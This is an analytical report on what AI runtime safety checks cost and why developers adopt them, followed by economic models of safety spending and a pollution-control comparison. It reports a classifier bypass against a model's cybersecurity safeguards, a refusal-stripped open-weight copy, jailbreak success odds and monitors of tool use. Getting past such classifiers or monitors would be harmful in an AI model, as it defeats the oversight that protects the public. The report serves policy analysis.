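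### Anthropic's classifiers and its cheaper models

Anthropic was already running safeguards against biological and chemical weapons before it published the design that needs less computing in January 2026. Kramár and colleagues quote its 2025 explanation that it could not rule out needing the safeguards it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Its early classifiers blocked what Anthropic calls a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. A narrow topic limits false positives but saves little computing, because a classifier has to process all the traffic to find the few requests on that topic.

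By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Haiku is the smallest, so a separate classifier adds the largest percentage to its cost. A classifier of Haiku's own size would add about 100% if it processed everything, but only about 5.5% if a probe like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' final system screened the traffic first. Anthropic has not published the design of Haiku 5.5's classifiers, but this arithmetic suggests that cheaper checks made it practical to protect the model.

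According to the documentation, however, Anthropic sets safeguards for each model and category of harm based on the model's capability. Small models have improved quickly, so Haiku 5.5 may have become capable enough to need a check. Both explanations predict that checks would spread from expensive models to cheap ones.

In June 2026, five months after Cunningham and colleagues described their 1% system, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. A similar system would probably have added little to the computing bill, so the price of computing is a poor explanation for the gap. The model's weaker hacking ability is a better one. Cost in a wider sense may still have mattered, because Anthropic would have had to train the system for that model and accept false positives on ordinary programming work.

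### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 together in June 2026, both built on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos.

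Anthropic gave Mythos to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for companies that defend computer systems, and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for them. It planned to offer selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity safeguards still in place.

All of these customers use the same set of weights. Anthropic can switch two safeguards on or off separately, so it can offer four combinations. If it had trained the restrictions into the weights, it might have needed to train, test and host four models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says security teams can now also apply for advanced capabilities on the cheaper Sonnet 5.5.

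Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same price, less than half that of their predecessor, Mythos Preview. The later 5.2 versions also matched each other in price. It is hard to infer the cost of the classifiers from these equal prices. Mythos customers skip some of the checks, which should make them slightly cheaper to serve, but Anthropic has to vet these customers, and they might have paid more for the abilities they get.

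Training can also support different levels of access if the developer controls the servers. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra with an additional, stricter refusal boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Under this setting, Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI still needs a runtime system to decide which accounts get the stricter setting.

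OpenAI's results show how much security professionals benefit from having different levels of access for different users. Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing code to prove that a vulnerability was real when it ran with its standard safeguards, and 92% when it ran with the access given to vetted users of the Daybreak Blue programme. A single level of access for everyone would either deny defenders this help or offer it to attackers as well. A training fix that cost less than a runtime check could therefore still be the worse choice if it prevented a lab from making exceptions for vetted users.

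### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw them three days later. After learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

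The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed only routine defensive work.

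Anthropic intended Fable's classifiers to block some of that work. It sets its classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin, and it gave Fable a larger one than any earlier model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, the government approved access to Mythos for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also confirmed the change.

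Anthropic describes changing the classifier and mentions no change to the model's weights. The process took 18 days, including talks with the government, so the classifier itself may have taken much less time. Safety fine-tuning can be quick too, but the developer then has to repeat its tests for side effects, whereas a new classifier mainly changes which requests get through. Its mistakes are also easier to reverse, and Axios reported that Anthropic had relaxed its biology classifier by September.

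### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of open weights

A developer can suspend a model or replace its classifier only on computers it controls. Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, so it cannot recall downloaded copies or make their users run or update a classifier.

Refusals learned in training offer little more protection. *Kimi K3 Abliterated*, published on the sharing site Hugging Face, is a copy of an earlier Moonshot model with its weights changed to suppress most refusals. Keeping a model from learning dangerous skills is more promising, because an attacker then has to supply those skills.

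Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives comparison scores for two other open-weight models.

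| Model | Hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the skill needed to attack software is also needed to write and debug it, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Kimi's launch post also says K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so the model probably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security.

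Computing cost explains little of Moonshot's choice, because even a classifier that cost nothing to run would not have protected downloaded copies of the model. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid expanding what hackers could do with open weights, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

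Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. UK and US government agencies had tested K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it network access. The Decoder reported a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot was also under political pressure because the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

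### Runtime checks at OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as having High hacking ability, and it has strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch since, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has several runtime checks.

Fast classifiers, some of them probes, scan every conversation for discussion of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules then reviews the conversations they flag. In higher-risk uses, probes also check for signs that Astra is about to produce something harmful. If they detect any, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether to continue.

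Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, and looks for harmful steps that the user did not request or authorise, such as transferring private data. It runs without pausing the model, so it can stop a task but may act too late to prevent the first harmful step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring uses significant compute, so OpenAI adopted it despite the expense.

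GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models in the same family, have the safeguards that OpenAI designed for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. OpenAI rates both as High in hacking ability and Astra as Critical, the next level up, and gives this as the reason for the difference in safeguards. But Astra is also the most expensive of the three, so an expensive monitor adds a smaller percentage to its price. Either capability or a wish to keep the cheaper models cheap could alone explain OpenAI's choices.

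OpenAI improved its safety training while adding these monitors, rather than treating one as a substitute for the other. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks designed to defeat earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. Some of OpenAI's fixed costs served both kinds of measure. For example, one part of its automated testing attacked both Astra and its safeguards. Just running Astra for these attacks took about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $300,000 at a hypothetical $1.50 an hour.

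Google DeepMind gives cost as a reason for its choice of check. Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect cyberattack requests without the expense of running a second large model on all traffic. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that ran Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

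When setting the score at which a probe flags a request, Google's researchers gave the most weight to avoiding false positives on ordinary traffic. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google still deployed probes, apparently because it judged an imperfect check worth having when it cost almost nothing to run and rarely bothered users.

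The table summarises the companies' choices and the reasons they give for them.

| Model | Runtime checks | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation | Abilities that could cause serious harm |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Classifiers set for the individual model | Safeguards in line with capability |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cascade on all conversations, probes in higher-risk uses, monitoring of tool use | Critical hacking ability and the risk of unauthorised actions |
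| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | The GPT-5.6 safeguards | High hacking ability, below Critical |
| Gemini | Probes for cyberattack requests | Refusal training is not robust enough, and a second model is expensive |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None that a person who downloads it has to run | Training data cut to avoid extending what open models can do |

### Capability, robustness, law and reputation

Capability thresholds seem to best explain why the most capable models have the heaviest checks. They also change what a company compares a check's cost with. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, and said general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. Two months later, the new classifiers let it sell a model of similar ability to the public. In the earlier example of a market with one seller, a check with a 24% overhead reduced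 monthly profit from $1,600 to $1,414. If the seller could not release the model without the check, the alternative would be to earn nothing, so the check would be well worth running.

Cost can still affect the thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote that definition, and its leaders decide which safeguards are enough for a model that meets it. A company that expected the safeguards to be very expensive could set the threshold higher or accept weaker protection.

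Developing safeguards also takes time, which the overhead does not include. Anthropic says it accepted overly broad biology safeguards because it wanted to release Fable safely as soon as it could. A more precise classifier would have annoyed fewer users but might have delayed the launch. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

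Robustness explains why better training has not replaced runtime checks. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. If an attacker tried ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

The example shows why a high refusal rate may not be enough against someone who can keep trying, although real attempts are not independent and these prompts are harder than most. A runtime system can also detect repeated attempts and restrict the account. Robustness is a weaker explanation for which checks companies choose, since Google adopted probes that a determined attacker can still defeat.

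Legal risk became much more concrete in June 2026 with an order against Anthropic, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known US use of export controls of its kind. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and costs $4 million a day to run. An 18-day suspension would cost its developer $108 million in lost profit. A check with a 1% overhead costs $14.6 million a year, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a suspension by about 14 percentage points. A check with a 24% overhead costs $350 million a year, which is more than the suspension would cost, so avoiding the suspension could not justify it alone. Legal risk can therefore give a company enough reason to adopt a check when the check costs little.

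Fable already had classifiers before the order, so the order cannot explain why Anthropic adopted them. It helps explain why Anthropic quickly replaced one of them with a stricter version, even though the company's own tests suggested the Amazon method was not dangerous.

Reputation has pushed companies both toward and away from strict safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers were angry about Fable's hidden downgrades before Anthropic made them visible. The article also mentions observers who suspect that Anthropic emphasizes safety partly to advertise how powerful its models are. If they are right, strict safeguards could attract some customers while false positives drive others away.

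It is hard to tell from four companies' accounts how much each of these influences matters, because their models became more capable during the same months in which checks became cheaper and governments more demanding. The companies also choose what to disclose. A company may readily say that a check was expensive when it has just found a cheaper one, or when the expense makes it look responsible. It has less reason to announce that it dropped a useful check to save money, so the public record probably understates how often cost was the deciding factor.

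The accounts are better evidence about how cost affects the design of checks. Cunningham et al. and Kramár et al. both describe the expense they wanted to avoid, the cheaper method they built, and its use or intended use on live traffic. This makes it believable that cost led to probes and cascades, even without a comparison group. To learn whether cost also determines which models get any check, researchers would need the date, overhead and false positive rate of each check on each model, including checks that a company tested and rejected. The most useful cases would be older models whose abilities had not changed when a check became cheaper. If companies then added the check to those models, with no new law or scandal to prompt them, cost would be the likely reason.

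## Safety spending by model developers and by the firms that build on them

A deployer can add its own safety measures to a model it buys, so the safety of the final product depends on what both the developer and the deployer spend. Each may spend less if it expects the other to spend more. Two recent economic models of this problem differ on whether a weak safety rule for deployers can make products less safe.

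### A developer and a specialist

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) describe a game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model, for instance for use in hospitals. They built it on *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), their earlier model of how two such companies share the work of improving an AI product, and added safety and regulation. The game has four steps:

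1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level x, or abandons the project.
4. The specialist raises the safety level from x to y, or abandons the project.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. Otherwise, their profits in the simplest version are:

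developer's profit = δry − c₀x²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)ry − c₁(y − x)²

Here, r is the revenue from each unit of safety in the final product, δ is the developer's share of revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set each company's cost of safety work. Buyers pay more for a safer product, so both companies have a reason to invest even if no rule requires it. Costs are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

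Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. The specialist gains most by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The developer knows this and also adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer can now invest nothing in safety and rely on the specialist to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves the 0.0625 it was spending on safety, so its profit rises to 0.2. The specialist's safety spending rises from 0.0625 to 0.16, but the specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business. The final product is less safe than it was without the rule.

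Without the rule, this would have backfired on the developer, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25 and the less safe product would have brought in much less money.

The table shows other rules in the same example, keeping the revenue split equal. The figures follow from Laufer and colleagues' formulas.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
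|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule for the specialist lowers safety in this example only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its investment. At 0.5 or above, the final product has to be at least as safe as before, although the developer still leaves most of the work to the specialist. A regulator that knew how safe products already were could avoid the problem by setting the minimum at or above that level. But safety is hard to measure, and a regulator might choose a low minimum because it seems cautious.

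Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist lowers safety. This happens because a minimum just below the existing safety level costs the developer almost no revenue but lets it cut its own spending substantially. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer gets a larger share of revenue. In their example, the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator sets a minimum of 0.49. The developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%, the specialist earns nothing, and safety falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.49.

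The last row of the table shows that rules for both companies can double safety and make both more profitable. The companies could not reach this result by themselves, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding its usual 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised. A rule makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

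These results also appear when the companies choose performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 versions of that game with different rules and revenue splits. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist again reduced safety, and rules that were roughly as demanding for both companies could make both better off. In another example with one developer and three specialists, a safety minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding one for the developer prevented this.

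The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026 (Yildirim, 2026, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*). In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gave the example of a company that builds an app for clinical notes. If a rule covers only that company, the company may do more safety work while the model's developer does less, and the app may end up no safer.

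### One developer and several competing firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model for customer service. The model might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which could damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine. Tsoy analyzes only common, less serious errors like this one, not catastrophic risks.

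The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much further training to do, and chooses how much to sell. Leaving aside the fee, each unit the firm sells costs:

cost per unit = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

The symbols have the following meanings:

- a is the cost per unit with a perfectly trained model
- b is the extra cost of accidents per unit if nobody does any further safety training
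- k is the number of safety examples the firm collects for training
- n is the number the developer collects, counted so that a model with no further training has n = 1
- ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures how useful the developer's examples are for the firm's particular work
- β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases

The sum k + n^ρ is the total safety training behind the firm's product. If β is 1, doubling this total halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

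A firm keeps collecting examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. This gives Tsoy's formula for the firm's choice:

k* = max(0, kₘ − n^ρ)

kₘ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here, λ is the cost of each example the firm collects, A is the profit it loses for each $1 rise in its cost per unit, and kₘ is the total training it wants. The firm makes up any difference between kₘ and what the developer has already provided. If the developer has provided more than kₘ, the firm adds nothing.

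A depends on the size of the market and the strength of competition:

q* = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq* / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

In these formulas, q* is approximately the amount each firm sells per customer, w is the developer's computing cost per unit, m is the number of firms, M is the number of customers, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how similar the firms' products are. The 1 in the formula for q* is the most a customer would pay for a first unit, here $1.

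Suppose two firms serve 100 million customers, with a = $0.30, w = $0.10 and γ = 0.5. Each firm sells 0.24 units per customer, or 24 million units, and A is 25.6 million. A one-cent rise in a firm's cost per unit therefore costs it $256,000. Of that, $240,000 is the extra cost of its existing sales, and the other $16,000 reflects business it loses to its rival.

If b = $0.01, λ = $10 and β = 1, then kₘ is √(0.01 × 25,600,000 / 10), or 160 examples. If the developer has collected 2,500 examples and ρ is 0.5, these are worth √2,500, or 50, of a firm's own, so each firm collects the remaining 110 itself.

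Competition pushes this number up, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. The two firms in the example would together earn more if each aimed for 139 instead of 160. But customers also benefit from the lower costs, and a target of 183 would be best for firms and customers combined. In very competitive markets, firms can exceed even that level. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to customers, so it cannot be used to determine how much safety training would be best for society.

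Tsoy assumes that a firm's training helps only that firm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that when one deployer checks AI systems' work, others also benefit from the tools, precedents and safety knowledge this creates. It concludes that each deployer does too little checking because it bears the whole cost of its own. Tsoy's assumption fits training on a travel agency's private booking records, while the 2026 paper's seems better suited to finding a new jailbreak, which could help every deployer that learned of it.

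### Why the developer may underinvest

The developer in Tsoy's model does not pay for accidents, but it can charge more for a safer model because accidents are expensive for its customers. How much more it can charge depends on its bargaining power, φ, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and each of the developer's examples costs it $0.10, perhaps because another model writes them. Increasing its collection from 2,500 examples to 10,000 would cost the developer another $750. The larger collection would be worth 100 of each firm's own examples instead of 50, so each firm could collect 50 fewer and save $500. The two firms' combined saving of $1,000 would exceed the developer's extra spending, but the developer would recover only half of it, or $500, through higher fees. It therefore stops at 2,500, although 10,000 would maximise the combined profits of all three companies.

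Together, the two firms would be willing to pay the missing $250. But each negotiates its fee separately, and only after the developer has spent the money, so neither has a reason to cover the developer's loss.

As long as the firms still do some training themselves, the developer's best choice is:

n* = (mφ(Mq*/B)ρλ/λₚ)^(1/(1−ρ))

λₚ is the cost of each of the developer's examples, and B depends on the type of fee. The level that maximises the companies' combined profits has the same formula without φ(Mq*/B), the share of the firms' savings that the developer gets to keep. The number of firms, m, raises the developer's investment because every firm benefits from the same examples. With six firms in the example instead of two, the developer would do all the safety training itself.

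With two firms, the developer's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the products less safe, because each firm still aims for 160 and makes up whatever the developer leaves out, at a higher cost. The firms do not make up a shortfall beyond kₘ, so underinvestment makes the products less safe only if the total training that maximises combined profits is higher than kₘ. With ten firms and a φ of 0.2, for example, each product would get total training of 107, although 112 would maximise combined profits.

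### Subscription and per-token fees

Tsoy compares two kinds of fee. With a per-token fee, the developer adds its profit margin to the price of every token. With a subscription, the firm pays the computing cost of its tokens plus a fixed sum.

The developer invests more in safety under a subscription, because a fixed sum transfers money from the firm to the developer more efficiently than token prices do. A higher price per token raises the cost of each unit the firm sells, so the firm sells less and loses business to its rivals. In the example with two firms, a firm loses about $1.07 in profit for every $1 of margin it pays through token prices, but exactly $1 for every $1 it pays as a fixed sum. Firms therefore bargain harder against token charges.

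Under subscriptions, B in the formula equals Mq*, so the developer keeps a share φ of the firms' savings, or 50 cents per dollar. Under per-token fees, B equals A, and the developer keeps 47 cents per dollar. The developer collects 2,500 examples under subscriptions and 2,197 under per-token fees.

The difference is much larger when competition is stronger. With five firms selling very similar products (γ = 0.9), the developer would keep 33 cents per dollar under per-token fees and collect 57% fewer examples than under subscriptions. Developers usually charge deployers by the token, which is worse for safety in this model. But most deployers pay a published price without negotiating, so the result applies best to large customers with their own contracts.

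### Rules for developers and for deployers

The next table applies different rules to the example with two firms and subscription fees. A rule for deployers sets a minimum for the total training behind each product, while a rule for the developer sets a minimum for n.

| Rule | Value of the developer's training to each firm | Examples each firm adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 110 | 160 |
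| Deployers: total of at least 150 | 50 | 110 | 160 |
| Deployers: total of at least 200 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Developer: n of at least 10,000 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Developer: n of at least 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Tsoy proves that no rule lowers the total amount of training anywhere in the model. A weak rule for deployers has no effect, because they already want more training than it requires. A moderate rule for the developer does not make products safer either, because deployers cut their own training by the same amount, but it saves money because the developer can provide the training more cheaply. In Laufer and colleagues' game, by contrast, a minimum of 0.4 for the developer raised the final safety level from 0.5 to 0.65, because the specialist still added its usual 0.25.

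Which strict rule is cheaper depends on the number of firms. To reach a total of 200 with two firms, the companies together spend $3,250 on safety training under the rule for deployers and $4,000 under the rule for the developer. With three firms, they spend about $4,300 under the rule for deployers and still $4,000 under the rule for the developer. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) gives a practical reason to regulate the original developers as well. The firms that modify their models are many, varied and growing in number, so regulating each one directly could be difficult and discourage innovation.

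Strict rules can also drive companies out. In Tsoy's model, firms may stop using AI if they have to do too much training, and the developer may leave the market. In the earlier game with an equal revenue split, no product is viable if the specialist's minimum is above 2.

Tsoy attributes the absence of backfiring to differences in how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining. One difference is that when the developer does less in Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds only the same amount as before, so safety falls unless a rule forces the specialist to do more. In Tsoy's model, the deploying firms voluntarily make up the whole shortfall, so a minimum below the level they already want gives the developer no new reason to do less.

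The timing and content of the bargain matter too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer and the specialist agree on how to split revenue before either invests, and the developer's share does not fall when the specialist has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, the developer negotiates its fee after investing, and the fee depends on the firm's gain after paying for safety, so a developer that leaves more of the safety work to firms can't charge them as much.

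This second difference alone prevents backfiring in the first example, even with the original costs. Suppose that after the developer invests, the two firms agree on a fixed fee that the specialist pays the developer, equal to half of what remains after the specialist's safety spending. Without a rule, the developer invests 0.25, the specialist adds 0.5, and the developer earns 0.1875. Now the regulator sets a minimum of 0.7 for the specialist, slightly below the 0.75 reached without a rule. If the developer invested nothing, the specialist would spend 0.49 to reach 0.7, leaving 0.21 to share. The developer would earn only 0.105, so it keeps investing 0.25.

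A weak rule is therefore most likely to backfire when a contract fixes the developer's share of revenue in advance but lets the developer reduce its safety work later. The risk is lower if customers can demand a discount for a less safe model. Neither paper tests its predictions on real contracts, so it is unclear which situation is more common.

In a model of medical AI, a weak rule for users can also be worse than a strong one, because it leads them to avoid a tool without leading the developer to improve it. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) examines a US rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms. In the model, a doctor is liable for following a wrong recommendation from an AI tool that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group. As liability increases, the doctor at first uses the tool less for those patients, who lose its benefits. At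 higher levels of liability, the developer improves the tool's accuracy for them, and use recovers. Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can harm both groups, partly because the developer may lower accuracy a lot for one group to raise it slightly for the other.

Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the developer recovers the cost through higher fees. If the regulator instead adds new liability, safety investment can rise because accidents become more expensive, or fall because the market that pays for safety training shrinks.

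Both main models assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly. If a deployer could pass an inspection without making its product safer, a rule might achieve much less than either model predicts. Both models also include only one developer. Tsoy argues that competition between developers would mainly lower fees, without changing safety investment, as long as switching between them was difficult. Firms that used an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety training in total, because they would have to do it all themselves. Tsoy's formulas also assume that the firms are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business.

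### Adding a runtime check to Tsoy's model

Both models treat safety as an investment, like a training fix, and neither includes a check that costs money on every query. The extension below is not part of Tsoy's paper. It adds the cost of a runtime check, s, to the computing cost per unit, w:

q* = (1 − a − w − s) / (2 + γ(m − 1))

With an overhead of 24%, s is 24% of $0.10, or $0.024. In the two-firm example, q* falls by 4%, from 0.6/2.5 (0.24) to 0.576/2.5 (0.2304), and A falls by the same percentage. When β is 1, kₘ depends on the square root of A, so it falls by about 2%.

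| | No check | 24% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check per unit, s | $0 | $0.024 | $0.001 |
| Units sold per customer by each firm, q* | 0.24 | 0.2304 | 0.2396 |
| Total training each firm wants, kₘ | 160 | 156.8 | 159.9 |
| Examples each firm adds, k* | 110 | 106.8 | 109.9 |

A firm that sells less has fewer accidents to prevent, so it has less reason to pay for training. The developer's contribution stays at 50, because its best choice does not depend on w while the firms are still training. The firms' training falls by about 3% with a 24% overhead and by about 0.1% with a 1% overhead. These figures apply to subscription fees, under which each firm pays the full computing cost of its tokens. With per-token fees, the developer would absorb part of that cost by accepting a lower margin, so sales and training would fall less.

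The calculation leaves out the check's safety benefit. Suppose the check prevents a fixed share of the avoidable accidents, which reduces b by that share. The avoidable accident cost per unit, b/kₘ, then equals √(bλ/A). A check with a 24% overhead lowers A by 4%, so it has to prevent more than 4% of these accidents to make the product safer. If it prevented half of them, the firms would reduce their own training so much that avoidable accident costs would fall by only about 28%.

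That response makes sense for mistakes that embarrass a travel agency. It is less likely for a check against biological weapons, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the market and the agency would save little by preventing it. The agency would pay part of the check's cost and might do slightly less training against ordinary mistakes. Tsoy's model can't be used to compare that loss with the value of preventing an attack, because it excludes catastrophic risks.

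## What pollution control shows about equipment that costs money to run

Power plants and diesel cars provide evidence that neither of those models does about what companies do once a safety measure is in place. Their makers and owners can often reduce pollution either by buying expensive equipment or by paying more each day, for instance for cleaner fuel. Much of the equipment also uses up chemicals whenever it runs, just as a runtime check uses computing power. US power plants have reported their emissions for decades, so researchers can see what equipment owners bought and whether they kept using it.

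### How cost recovery favoured expensive equipment

In the early 2000s, coal plants in 19 eastern US states had to prepare for a new federal limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that help form smog. Each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted during the summer. It received some permits free and could buy more, install controls or generate less electricity. The most effective control was selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects ammonia into the exhaust gas before the gas passes over a catalyst. SCR can remove about 90% of the nitrogen oxides but could cost more than $50 million per generating unit. Modified burners and similar changes cut emissions by 15–50%.

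Twelve of the states had recently opened electricity generation to competition, so most plants there had to recover their spending by selling at the market price. In the other seven, state commissions still set electricity prices and let utilities raise them to pay for pollution controls. In *Emissions Trading, Electricity Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement*, Fowlie (2010) used this difference to study plants' choices and found that deregulated plants were less likely than regulated or publicly owned ones to choose options that needed a lot of capital.

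*Emissions Trading, Electricity Industry Restructuring, and Investment in Pollution Abatement* (Fowlie, 2005), an earlier version of the study, describes the method. The programme covered 702 coal units, of which 588 had enough data to analyse. Fowlie could not observe what managers had expected each option to cost, so she estimated the costs with industry software that uses more than 60 details about each unit. She then used a statistical model to measure how strongly capital and running costs affected the chance that a manager would choose an option.

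Average costs were very similar in regulated and deregulated markets, yet a much larger share of the regulated capacity got selective catalytic reduction (SCR). High capital costs reduced installation at older plants more than at newer ones, probably because an older plant has fewer years left to recover the money. This effect was stronger in deregulated markets.

Fowlie assumes that a manager chooses the option with the lowest value of:

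annual cost = a × V + b × l × K

l = r(1 + r)^T / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

V is the yearly running cost, including permits, and K is the price of the equipment. The factor l turns K into a yearly payment at an interest rate of r over T years. The weights a and b measure how much the manager cares about each kind of cost. In a regulated market, the weights can represent the share of each cost that the company cannot pass on to its customers.

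Suppose selective catalytic reduction (SCR) equipment costs $30 million and saves $3.3 million a year in permits, after its own running costs. A deregulated owner that bears all the costs, pays 12% interest and wants its money back within 10 years would pay $5.3 million a year for the equipment, so buying permits is cheaper. A regulated utility that pays 5% over 20 years would pay $2.4 million a year. If it can pass on to customers 90% of its capital costs but only half of its running costs, including permits, it bears $0.24 million of that payment and keeps $1.65 million of the saving. It would still choose SCR if the equipment cost $100 million, although its customers would then pay far more than the permits would have cost.

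The utility has a further reason to buy equipment if the commission lets it earn a higher return on capital than it pays to raise the money. Economists call this incentive the Averch–Johnson effect.

Fowlie's comparison can't fully separate the effect of cost-recovery rules from the effects of other differences between the states. Plants in deregulated states already had lower emission rates, because many had faced stricter local rules. Credit ratings also fell sharply for companies that sold power at market prices, which made borrowing more expensive. Expensive borrowing and uncertain cost recovery both discourage capital spending, so the result is better evidence about competitive markets as a whole than about any one rule.

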